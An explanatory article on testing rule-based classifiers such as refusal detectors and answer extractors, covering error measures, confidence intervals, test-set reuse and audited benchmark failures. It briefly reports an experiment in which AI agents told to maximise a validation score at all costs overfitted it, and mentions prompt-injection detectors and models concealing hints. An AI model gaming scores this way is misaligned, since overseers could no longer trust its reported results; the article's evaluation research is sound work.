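# Adversarial testing of rule-based classifiers

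## Rule-based classifiers and how they are tested

In April 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe found that they could not open accounts with AOL, an American online service new to the British market. AOL's sign-up software rejected text containing certain obscene words, and the second to fifth letters of "Scunthorpe" spell one of them. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) recounts that customer support told one resident that AOL now spelled the town's name with an "o" in place of the "u". A spokeswoman told the local newspaper that AOL had renamed the town to avoid causing offence and that technicians were working to remove the block.

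In the RISKS Digest (1996), a moderated forum on the hazards of computer systems, Flavian Wallis pointed out that the new spelling replaced an English vulgarity with the French word for the same thing. Another reader recommended encrypting e-mail to get past such filters, but Peter Miller replied in a later issue (1996) that encrypted text could contain the four blocked characters by chance. Programmers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem, and it still happens. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a *Guardian* report from May 2020 that Twitter's anti-pornography filters had kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, off the list of trending topics. Several misspellings of his name trended instead.

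AOL's filter was a rule-based classifier, a program that assigns labels by fixed, written conditions. A learned classifier instead adjusts numerical weights until its output fits a large number of labelled examples, and the result is usually hard for a person to read. *Data Mining Classification* (Tan, Steinbach and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule-based classifier as a collection of "if…then" rules, each joining a condition to a label. Algorithms can extract such rules from data, and much of the academic literature covers how. In AI evaluation and security monitoring, a person usually writes the rules.

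Adversarial testing means running a classifier on inputs written or selected because they are likely to make it fail. AOL could have tested its filter on the names of Britain's ten largest cities and seen no errors, but searching a gazetteer for place names that contain a forbidden word would have found Scunthorpe in minutes.

### The parts of a rule-based classifier

Before writing any rules for a rule-based classifier, a developer has to decide what text the program will read, which may be a whole document or a small piece of one. *Omni-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to reason with images as well as text, describes a checker that looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:" in a model's output and grades only the answer it finds there. Most programs also normalise the text, which means removing differences that should not affect the label, such as capitalisation or extra spaces. *Where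 the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes checkers for mathematical answers that extract a piece of text, normalise it and compare it with a reference answer.

The conditions themselves are usually patterns. A pattern can be a plain phrase, or it can be a regular expression (regex), a formal pattern that describes a set of text strings. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) includes a regex for refusals that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

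`\bi (must|have to) (decline|refuse)\b`

The upright bar means "or", so this line covers "I must decline", "I must refuse", "I have to decline" and "I have to refuse". The `\b` at each end matches only at the edge of a word. If AOL's filter had required a word edge on both sides of the obscenity, it would have allowed "Scunthorpe".

The order of the rules matters when an input satisfies more than one rule and those rules assign different labels. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with five rules for sorting animals. A turtle satisfies the rule for reptiles because it does not give birth to live young and cannot fly, but it also satisfies the rule for amphibians because it lives in water some of the time. If the program uses the highest rule that applies, and the reptile rule is above the amphibian rule, it labels the turtle a reptile. None of the five rules applies to the dogfish shark, a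 cold-blooded animal that bears live young. For such cases, whoever writes the rules supplies a default label, which the program assigns when no rule applies.

An ordered list of this kind is called a rule list or decision list. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) represents it as K rules, with conditions p₁ to p_K and labels q₁ to q_K, followed by a default label q₀. For a given input, the program finds the smallest k for which p_k is true and assigns q_k. If no condition is true, it assigns q₀.

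Many classifiers also contain exceptions, which stop a rule from firing in a stated circumstance. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used one while studying how often chatbots refuse legitimate requests from students who defend computer networks in a competition. The study searched the students' requests for eleven words associated with attacks, including "shell", a program through which a user types commands to a computer. Because PowerShell is a Microsoft tool that administrators use every day, the code replaced "powershell" with a placeholder before the search. The search patterns matched only at word edges, which should already have kept "shell" from matching inside "powershell", so the exception looks like a second guard against the same mistake.

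### Why people still use rules

Rules cost little to run. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the programs that score model answers during training, lists low cost and the absence of human annotation among the attractions of automatic checking. Xin ran four answer checkers on ordinary processors, without the specialised chips that large models need, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

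Rules also give the same text the same label every time, as long as nobody changes the rules, the settings or the underlying software. Campbell and colleagues chose keyword rules to annotate their data for scalability and reproducibility, and accepted that this might introduce some noise.

A person can inspect a rule list. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) calls the decision process of such lists completely transparent to the user, which is fair for a short list but less so for a long one. A rule in an ordered list applies only when the conditions of all earlier rules are false, so understanding one rule typically means considering the earlier ones too, as *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) points out. Madzime and Meyer add, in *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning*, that although an interpretable model shows which rule produced a label, readers naturally see some rules as defaults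 and others as exceptions, and the logic of the rules is not guaranteed to support that reading.

Most of the evidence on how such classifiers fail comes from three current uses. AI developers use rules to grade model answers for benchmarks and for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for each response the rules accept. Researchers use them to count a chatbot's refusals without reading every reply. Security teams use them to raise alerts when a system log entry matches a written description of suspicious activity.

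### A small refusal detector

A very small refusal detector serves as a running example. It reads a chatbot's whole reply and ignores capitalization. If the reply contains "sorry", "I cannot" or "I can't", the detector labels it "refusal"; otherwise, it labels it "answer". In the notation above, K is 3, all three rules have the label "refusal", and the default q₀ is "answer". Because the three rules have the same label, their order does not matter, and there are no exceptions.

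Researchers use similar but longer lists. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) lists about fifty refusal strings, including "Sorry", "but I cannot" and "I can't provide", and less obvious entries such as "creativity" and "awesome coffee". *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* has ten patterns for refusals and four separate ones for apologies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, distinguishes explicit ones, such as "I can't help with that", from implicit ones, such as "I don't feel comfortable". Two of the small detector's three phrases are of the explicit kind.

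The table below shows how the detector classifies eight ordinary replies to harmless requests. A refusal here means a reply that declines, for any reason, to do what the user asked.

| What the user wanted | Reply | Correct label | Phrase found | Detector's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boiling time for a soft egg | "About six minutes once the water boils." | answer | none | answer |
| The capital of Australia | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | answer | none | answer |
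| Another word for "happy" | "You could use 'cheerful' or 'glad'." | answer | none | answer |
| A thank-you note to a neighbour | "Dear Sam, thank you for watering the plants while we were away." | answer | none | answer |
| A restaurant booking | "I cannot make bookings for you." | refusal | "I cannot" | refusal |
| The weather in Leeds right now | "I can't check live weather reports." | refusal | "I can't" | refusal |
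| A call to the dentist | "Sorry, making phone calls is beyond what I am able to do." | refusal | "sorry" | refusal |
| Next week's lottery numbers | "I'm sorry, but I can't predict a lottery draw." | refusal | "sorry", "I can't" | refusal |

The detector is right eight times out of eight.

### Outcomes and measures

A classifier with two labels has four possible outcomes, two correct and two wrong. A false positive is an input wrongly given the label that the rule looks for, in this case an answer labelled "refusal". A false negative is an input that should have received that label but didn't, in this case a refusal labelled "answer". This two-by-two table shows how many of the eight replies had each outcome.

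| | Truly a refusal | Truly an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "refusal" | True positives: 4 | False positives: 0 |
| Labelled "answer" | False negatives: 0 | True negatives: 4 |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are correctly flagged, or true positives divided by everything in the table's top row. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, or true positives divided by everything in the left-hand column. On the eight replies, both are 4/4, or 100%. Prevalence is the share of inputs that belong to the class in the data where the classifier is used. The left-hand column makes up half of this table only because we invented four replies of each kind, so the table doesn't show how often a chatbot refuses in real use.

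The measures are more informative when a classifier makes mistakes. Besides the keyword search described above, Campbell and colleagues wrote a set of regexes to detect refusals in the chatbots' replies. To check them, three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and took the majority vote as correct. The regexes agreed with the majority vote on 80.0% of the replies, but flagged 50.0% as refusals, compared with 35.0% for the majority vote.

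Those three percentages determine the whole table. The regexes and the people disagreed on 40 replies, and the regexes flagged 30 more replies than the people did, so there were 35 false positives and 5 false negatives. That leaves 65 true positives and 95 true negatives. The regexes caught 65 of the 70 refusals, a recall of about 93%, but only 65 of the 100 replies they flagged were refusals, a precision of 65%.

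The 35.0% refusal rate in the checked sample is a poor guide to how common refusals were overall. The regexes flagged 50.0% of the 200 conversations in that sample, but only 12.2% of all 2,390 conversations in the study. A simple random sample of 200 would almost never produce a gap that wide, so the checked sample probably had a higher proportion of refusals than the full data.

Other rules err in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which rule-based checkers for mathematics accepted very few wrong answers (precision was at least 0.99) but rejected a fair number of right ones (average recall was only 0.86 to 0.93).

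Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on what the label is for. In 2004 a reporter asked Matt Cutts, an engineer at Google, why the company's optional SafeSearch filter was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society, whose name contains the letters "sex". Cutts described the filter as a trade-off of "precision, recall and safety" (quoted by Smith) and said that people who opted in were mostly content for Google to be cautious. Google was accepting more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives, which may seem less reasonable to the organisations it wrongly hides.

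### Three kinds of test set

All of these measures depend on which examples go into the table, and people collect test examples for three different purposes.

A development set consists of labelled examples that the author consulted while writing or changing the rules. An author might read a few dozen replies, notice that many refusals begin with "I cannot", add the phrase to the list and run the program again. The eight replies above are development examples, since whoever picked them already had the three phrases in mind. A good score on a development set shows that the program does what its author intended on cases the author has already seen.

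Testers use a held-out set to estimate how often the finished rules err on the inputs they will normally receive. Its labelled examples must not have influenced the rules, and they should come from the same source as the data the classifier will run on. The 200 replies that Campbell and colleagues labelled can serve as a held-out set if nobody adjusted the regexes after seeing the labels, though the earlier reservation about sampling still applies.

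Testers use probes to find out how a rule fails. A probe is an input written or selected because it is likely to make a particular rule fail. For the refusal detector, that means a reply written with its three phrases in mind. Xin built probes for answer checkers by applying 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 correct answers. A checker should accept rewrites that keep the meaning, such as adding a full stop at the end, and reject those that change it, such as raising a number by one. Nobody has to label these examples by hand, because the kind of rewrite determines the correct verdict.

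Probes are a poor basis for estimating everyday error rates because they are written to find errors. Xin makes this point about the rewritten answers, noting that real model outputs do not contain each kind of variation equally often.

An example can also move from one set to another. When an author changes a rule to fix a failed probe or an error on a held-out example, that example has influenced the rules and now belongs to the development set. The author then needs fresh examples to estimate how often the new version errs.

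## What a high score on a hand-labelled test set shows

The refusal detector classified all eight replies correctly, but whoever wrote those replies already knew its three phrases. If a tester instead drew eight replies at random from a chatbot's real conversations, labelled them by hand, and found that the detector was right about all of them, that would be better evidence, but still weak. A detector that misclassifies a quarter of all replies would get a perfect score on such a sample one time in ten.

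### Sampling error

Let p be the true error rate, the share of all replies in the real conversations that the detector gets wrong. If the tester draws n replies independently, the chance that the detector gets every one of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, so a perfect score makes high values of p implausible. By the usual convention, the tester rules out any p that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining p is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

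p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a 95% upper bound on the error rate. It is close to 3/n for all but small samples, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Random items, all classified correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns that the absence of a side effect in a sample does not show that the treatment never causes it. A tester who wants more confidence can replace 0.05 in the exact formula with a smaller number, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* counts as an advantage over the rule of three. Using 0.01 raises the bound for 100 items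 from 3.0% to 4.5%.

For recall, n is the number of true cases, which can be far smaller than the test set. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are refusals and the detector scores 100 out of 100, as a labeller examined below did. The upper bound on its overall error rate is 3.0%, but the upper bound on its miss rate, the share of refusals that it labels as answers, is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. Lowering the second bound to 3% would take 100 refusals without a miss. If one reply in ten is a refusal, the tester would have to label about 1,000 replies to find that many.

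When a sample contains some errors, as most do, the textbook 95% interval for the error rate is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed error rate. This formula works well for large samples and middling rates, but poorly for the near-zero rates of good classifiers. With three errors in 100 items, it gives an interval from −0.3% to 6.3%, although an error rate can't be negative. With no errors, the interval has zero width, a failure that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes in evaluations of language models.

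The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It contains every p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors of p, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and the standard error comes from p itself instead of p̂. In symbols, the condition is |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

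For three errors in 100, the interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. For no errors, the upper limit is 3.7%, higher than the earlier 3.0% mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often several kinds of 95% interval contain the true value. The textbook interval consistently falls short of 95%. The Wilson interval is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and its lowest result was 89%, for a sample of 11 items and a true rate of 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores in small AI evaluations.

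The refusal regexes of Campbell and colleagues had a recall of 93% (Wilson interval 84% to 97%) and a precision of 65% (Wilson interval 55% to 74%). Both intervals are wide for a test set of 200 hand-labelled replies.

These intervals account only for random variation in which items were sampled. They are valid only if the items were drawn independently and at random from the data the rules will run on, the labels are correct, and the items did not influence the rules. If any of these conditions fails, a larger sample does not fix the problem.

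### When the class is rare

Testers often collect about as many positives as negatives, so that they have enough of each, but real data is seldom so balanced. A refusal detector with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 95% of refusals and 2% of answers. Among 10,000 replies of which half are refusals, it flags 4,750 refusals and 100 answers, so its precision is 98%. If only 1% of the 10,000 are refusals, the same rules flag 95 refusals and 198 answers, and the precision is 32%.

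In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence π,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

| Prevalence | Refusals flagged per 10,000 replies | Answers flagged per 10,000 replies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a classifier labels correctly, does not show when most alerts will be false. At 1% prevalence the detector is right about 98% of replies, and a program that labels everything "answer" is right about 99%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that researchers often cite class imbalance as a source of misleading metrics, and that some recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly. The program that labels everything "answer" has a balanced accuracy of only 50%.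 But the detector scores 96.5% at every prevalence in the table, so balanced accuracy does not show when most alerts will be false either.

To reach 90% precision at 1% prevalence, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.11%. By the zero-error formula, showing a rate that low requires about 2,800 negative examples with no false positives. Few hand-labelled sets are that large.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) deals with this by fixing the false-positive rate in advance. It tests detectors for prompt injection, which is text planted in an e-mail or a web page to give an AI agent instructions that its user never gave. Harmless text vastly outnumbers planted text in use, so Liu sets each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs and then compares how many injections each one catches. A set of written rules often has no threshold to adjust, but a tester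 can still report recall and the false-positive rate separately and calculate precision for the prevalence expected in use. If the tester deliberately collected extra refusals, the results can also be weighted back to the real proportions.

### When unclear items are missing

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cover letter and a personal reference, and it writes the letter but declines to vouch for someone it has never met. Labellers may disagree about whether this reply is a refusal or an answer. People building a test set may want to drop such items to avoid marking a rule wrong based on a disputed label.

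Removing unclear replies from the test set can raise the score a lot. If 80% of replies are clear, and the detector is right about 99% of those but only 70% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70, or about 93%. Out of 1,000 replies it gets 68 wrong, and 60 of those are among the replies that the tester removed. The published error rate would be 1%, when the real rate is nearly 7%.

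In some tasks, most items are unclear. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the online comments in its dataset, so a test set limited to comments on which all raters agreed would omit most of them.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, object that dropping disputed items removes the hardest cases and hides opinions that users still hold, even though the classifier will keep receiving such cases in use. To measure how disagreement affects a score, they used 1.8 million comments, each of which 4 to 10 people had rated as toxic or not. Treating the majority's label as correct, as is common practice, gave the best published classifier a ROC AUC of 0.95. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is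 no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Gordon and colleagues compared classifiers with each rater's own opinion instead. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which they estimated from about 100,000 repeat ratings, where the same person rated the same comment again. If a rater departs from their usual opinion with probability q, two of their ratings will differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so q can be estimated from how often people contradict themselves. On comments that split the raters roughly 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so q is about 18%. The researchers removed this noise from the ratings and treated the remaining disagreement as real difference of opinion.

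A program that always gives the majority's label gets a perfect score of 1 when it is tested against majority labels, as is common practice. Against individual opinions, its ROC AUC was 0.73 and its recall 49%. No classifier that gives one label per comment could do better. An actual classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73, and its recall from 83% to 50%. The size of the drop depends on how one estimates the noise in the ratings. A second method, which needs no repeat ratings, gave a ceiling of 0.81. The drop is smaller for tasks on which people largely agree. The majority-label program was still 99.7% accurate at identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and 91% accurate at sorting small photographs into ten categories.

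These were learned classifiers, but the argument is about the labels, so it applies equally to rules. It does not apply when a labeller ignores a study's written definition of "refusal". That labeller is mistaken, and there is no reason to count the label against the detector. Individual opinions are a better standard for toxicity, because that label is largely about whether the reader is offended.

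A written definition doesn't remove the difficulty if several definitions are reasonable. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had led a language model to a wrong answer, and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A list of 38 regexes for detecting any mention of the hint found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. A language model prompted to judge whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer found one in 69.7%. The totals are close, but for hints designed to test sycophancy, a tendency to go along with other people's views, the figures were 96.8% and 53.9%. The regexes would probably score very well on a test set if its labellers looked for mentions, and badly if they looked for reasons.

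### When the author reuses the test set

*Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Christopher Potts, gives the standard procedure, in which developers set the test set aside and score the system on it only after all development is complete. This is hard to stick to, because a developer who sees six errors in 100 replies will want to fix them, and with rules that is easy. The developer adds a phrase for each missed refusal and an exception for each false alarm, and the score becomes 100 out of 100. If each addition matches only the reply that prompted it, the error rate on new replies is still about 6%. But the zero-error formula would give an upper bound of 3.0%, because it assumes that the rules were finished before the sample was drawn.

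*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general account of this failure. If an analyst lists all the classifiers before testing them on one held-out set, a standard correction for multiple tests applies. In adaptive analysis, the analyst chooses each new classifier after seeing how the previous ones did, so each choice depends slightly on chance features of that set. This is much harder to correct for.

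One simulation used pure noise to demonstrate how choosing attributes with the help of a held-out set can inflate the score on that set. It had 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random numerical attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The simulated analyst used a check that looks careful, keeping an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was at least one standard deviation in size on each. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes should pass that check by luck. The analyst then built a classifier in which the strongest of these attributes each had a vote. With 500 attributes, its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set and 50% on fresh data. A sampling interval for 10,000 items extends only about one percentage point either side of the score, so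 it would have missed the true accuracy by some 12 points.

The proposed remedy is a reusable holdout, which keeps the held-out set behind an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a classifier, and the algorithm compares its average scores on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the classifier has not overfitted, that is, adapted to accidents of the training data. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a published result. In the experiment on pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported accuracies within about four points of the true value.

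The number of classifiers an analyst can check this way grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that may overfit grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) tries to overcome this second limit. Rule writers face more practical obstacles. The experiment used 10,000 held-out items, and even then its settings were looser than the proof requires. Thresholdout also returns only scores, and an author repairing a regex will usually want to read the reply it misclassified.

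There is some dispute about how much damage reusing a test set does in practice. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared two ways of choosing their settings, such as the learning rate. Choosing on the test set instead of on separate validation data raised the reported accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points on a well-known image benchmark and by 1 to 1.6 points on a paraphrase-recognition task. The ranking of the models hardly changed. However, each search was limited to 30 random combinations of settings, and Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert warn that people who tune by hand, learning from each result, could overfit more. A setting such as the learning rate also affects how a model handles every input, whereas an exception in a rule list can apply to just one.

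Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied a situation closer to a rule author's in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had AI agents develop models for eight datasets. Agents that learned only their validation score, or only whether each new model beat the previous best, overfitted very little. In a separate experiment, the agents could read the validation items and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. Most rule authors don't pursue a score that ruthlessly, and some tasks in this experiment had small or deliberately mislabelled validation sets to make cheating more rewarding. Still, people who repair rules generally read the items, which is a very different kind of access from seeing only a score.

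### Where the items and labels come from

A test set can also favour the rules even when nobody has revised them. If the same person writes the rules and the test, the test items tend to contain the phrases that the rules match, as the detector's first eight replies did. "That isn't something I can help with" contains none of the detector's three phrases, so the detector would label it an answer. Adding more items from the same author may not help, because someone who overlooked a way of refusing when writing the rules will probably overlook it again when writing the test.

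Test items that other people wrote can still come from too narrow a source. Liu found that PIGuard, a learned detector, caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in another benchmark, AgentDojo, while flagging 1% of harmless inputs in each. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. A different detector caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo but 15.2% in a third benchmark. False alarms also varied by source. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business e-mails, but 30.1% of the harmless records and confirmations that AgentDojo's software tools return to an agent.

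The labels can also be biased, because a labeller who can see the detector's output is likely to agree with it when a reply is hard to classify. If the detector is wrong about 20 of 200 replies and the labeller agrees with it on half of those, the test shows only 10 errors. The measured error rate is then 5%, when the true rate is 10%.

The same bias can enter later, when an author rechecks the items on which rule and label disagree and corrects any bad labels. This finds only the labelling mistakes that counted against the rule. Mistakes that matched the rule's output stay in the set, so the score can only go up. The bias is more extreme when a security team labels only the alerts it receives, because the team can estimate precision but will never see a false negative. Labelling a random sample before running the rules avoids most of this bias, and anyone who rechecks disagreements afterwards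 should also recheck some of the agreements.

### The case for clean test sets

A small, clear, hand-labelled set is still good at catching gross faults, such as a misplaced bracket that makes a regex match everything. If a fault causes errors on 20% of inputs, the chance that it causes none on 30 random items is about 0.1%. Running the set takes seconds, so an author can do it after every change.

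Clean sets also make it possible to compare two versions of the rules on the same items and labels. Encouragingly, Fregonara and colleagues found that reuse raised every model's score by a similar amount and left the order nearly intact. They also cite studies in which other researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and 11 to 14% on the other, but the better models still scored higher. However, the order can change when the items come from a different source. In Liu's study, a detector's rank on BIPIA was almost unrelated to its rank on AgentDojo.

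The strongest argument for clear items may be that their labels are easy to defend. When a rule classifies "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as a refusal, nobody will attribute the error to the label. Failures on deliberately difficult items are easier to dispute, and Potts asks in his slides whether the system or the dataset is at fault in such cases.

A high score on unaltered inputs may reveal little about how a system handles difficult ones. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 systems that answer questions about a passage of text, after adding a misleading sentence to each passage. One passage named a quarterback who had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the added sentence mentioned another quarterback, with jersey number 37, in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The best original score, 81.1, fell to 39.4 for the same system. The highest score on the altered passages was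 46.6, from a system that had ranked seventh on the originals.

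## Why rules misclassify

A rule tests for particular characters in a text, but people who use its label usually care about what the text means. This difference causes several kinds of error, and each needs its own fix. The small refusal detector, which matches the phrases "sorry", "I cannot" and "I can't", makes nearly all of these errors.

### Wordings missing from the list

The detector labels the refusal "I'm unable to open attachments" as an answer because its list of phrases covers only the wordings its author thought of or saw in examples.

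The same list of regexes can miss much more in one model's output than in another's. Young used regexes to detect when a model's written reasoning, or trace, acknowledges a hint. They matched 37.5% of the traces from Nemotron-Nano-9B, a small NVIDIA model. Three other language models then read the unmatched traces and, by majority vote, found an acknowledgement in almost half of them, which raised the total to 67.4%. For Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba, this second reading raised the total only from 97.5% to 98.9%.

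The two models are 60 points apart by regex alone, but 31.5 points apart after the second reading. The three readers may have applied a looser standard than the regexes, but much of the change probably comes from which phrases the list happened to include.

### Phrases matched without their context

The detector labels the reply "Sorry to hear about your cold. Honey and lemon may help" a refusal because it finds "sorry" and cannot distinguish sympathy from an apology for not helping. Quotations and titles cause the same error, such as when a chatbot names a song called "Sorry".

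In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models and found two clear cases of matching without context. One was in SECURE, a benchmark with multiple-choice questions. Its extractor, the rule that picks the answer out of a response, took the first option letter it found. Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, often began by repeating the list of options, so the extractor recorded the "A" at the top as the model's answer. On one SECURE task, 950 of the model's 1,072 responses were explanations or repeated lists instead of a plain choice. The model scored 48 percentage points below the median of the unaffected models.

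In the other case, the evaluation program treated error messages as answers. SecEval limits each response to five tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it returned an error message for all 2,189 questions. The program searched these messages for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to be correct, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. A score of 0.3% is low enough to make someone check the outputs, but on a true-or-false test the same mistake might have produced a believable 50%.

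### Negation and its scope

"I cannot recommend this bakery highly enough" is praise, but the detector labels it a refusal. A negative word applies to only part of a sentence, which linguists call its scope. Here the chatbot means that no recommendation would be strong enough, not that it cannot make one. Either statement could contain "I cannot", and the detector ignores the words that follow it.

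Rules that look for a positive statement can also match sentences that mean the opposite. Young's regexes match phrases such as "the professor suggested", which appears in both "I chose B because the professor suggested it" and "I will ignore what the professor suggested". Matching both is correct for a rule that detects mentions of the suggestion, but a rule that detects reliance on it should match only the first.

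A common fix for negation is to cancel a match if a negative word appears shortly before it. Suppose a rule matches "the plan failed" unless "no", "not" or "nobody" appears in the preceding five words. The rule wrongly matches "Nobody on the committee who read the final report believes the plan failed", because "nobody" is more than five words away. It also wrongly rejects "No, the plan failed", where "no" is nearby but doesn't negate the phrase. A wider window would fix the first error but cause more like the second. No window would help with "I doubt that the plan failed", which has no negative word. The fairness labeller audited below also made errors on negation, despite its perfect score on 100 hand-labelled items.

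### The part of the text that is read

The detector searches the whole reply. If a user asks for a letter turning down a job, and the chatbot writes "Dear Ms Hall, I cannot accept the post", the detector finds "I cannot" inside the letter and labels the reply a refusal. Searching only the first sentence would avoid some of these errors, but it would miss the refusal in "Your draft reads well. I can't send it for you, though."

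Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much this choice can matter when an extractor has to find a number. Verma saved Qwen3-8B's responses to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and scored the same responses with three extractors.

| What the extractor takes as the answer | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The last number anywhere in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
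| The number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| A number found through "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, or else the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The second extractor missed responses that gave the final value somewhere other than at the marker. The third often took a number from an intermediate step. The first did best on these responses, but Verma does not recommend it in general, and it is easy to defeat. For example, it would extract 14 from "The answer is 18, which is 4 more than last week's 14".

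Berriche and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CTI-Bench. In one of its tasks, the model must produce a CVSS vector, a standard code for the severity of a software vulnerability. The prompt includes an instruction to put the vector on the final line, but the benchmark's extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the response. AthenaBench has a very similar task, but its extractor reads only the final line. The researchers applied both rules to the same stored CTI-Bench responses. At least one rule found a vector in 7,142 responses, and the two rules gave different results for 30.4% of those.

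The two rules never disagreed on GPT-5.4's responses, but they disagreed on 96.5% of Primus-Merged's because that model tended to give a vector and then continue with unrelated text. A rule that reads only the final line penalises these responses even when the vector is right. That might be fair if the benchmark were also meant to test whether models follow formatting instructions, but Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test this.

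When a model produces its reasoning and its answer as separate texts, a classifier's result also depends on which text it searches. In *Lie to Me*, a companion to the study of hints, Young (2026) used keywords to look for acknowledgements of the hint in both. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged it, compared with 28.6% of the answers. A researcher who searched only the answers would conclude that these models usually conceal the hint, even though they usually acknowledge it in their reasoning.

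A token limit may also cut off the part of a response that a rule needs. In another of Verma's experiments on GSM8K, a 256-token limit cut off 59.2% of the responses, and accuracy was 51.55%. With a 1,024-token limit and the same extraction rule, accuracy was 93.18%.

### Rule order and the default label

Suppose the refusal detector's author adds a rule that labels any reply containing "here is" as an answer, and puts it at the top of the list. The detector will now label "Here is why I can't help with that" as an answer. The rule for "I can't" would have labeled it a refusal, but the detector stops at the first matching rule.

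Verma's first extractor takes the last number in the response, which gives 1,192 correct answers. The third extractor does this only if its other patterns find nothing. Those patterns often matched intermediate arithmetic, so trying them first led to a net loss of 472 correct answers.

A rule-based classifier assigns its default label when no rule matches. The input may clearly lack the feature the rules are meant to detect, or something unexpected may have gone wrong, and the label doesn't distinguish between these cases. For example, if a chatbot crashes and returns an empty reply, a refusal detector that defaults to "answer" will label the reply an answer.

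The prompt for CyberMetric, another benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, ends with an instruction to reply in the form "ANSWER: X". This wording caused problems for some models, and one of them, Foundation-Sec, returned an empty response to 490 of the 500 questions. The scoring program counted every empty response as wrong, so Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models.

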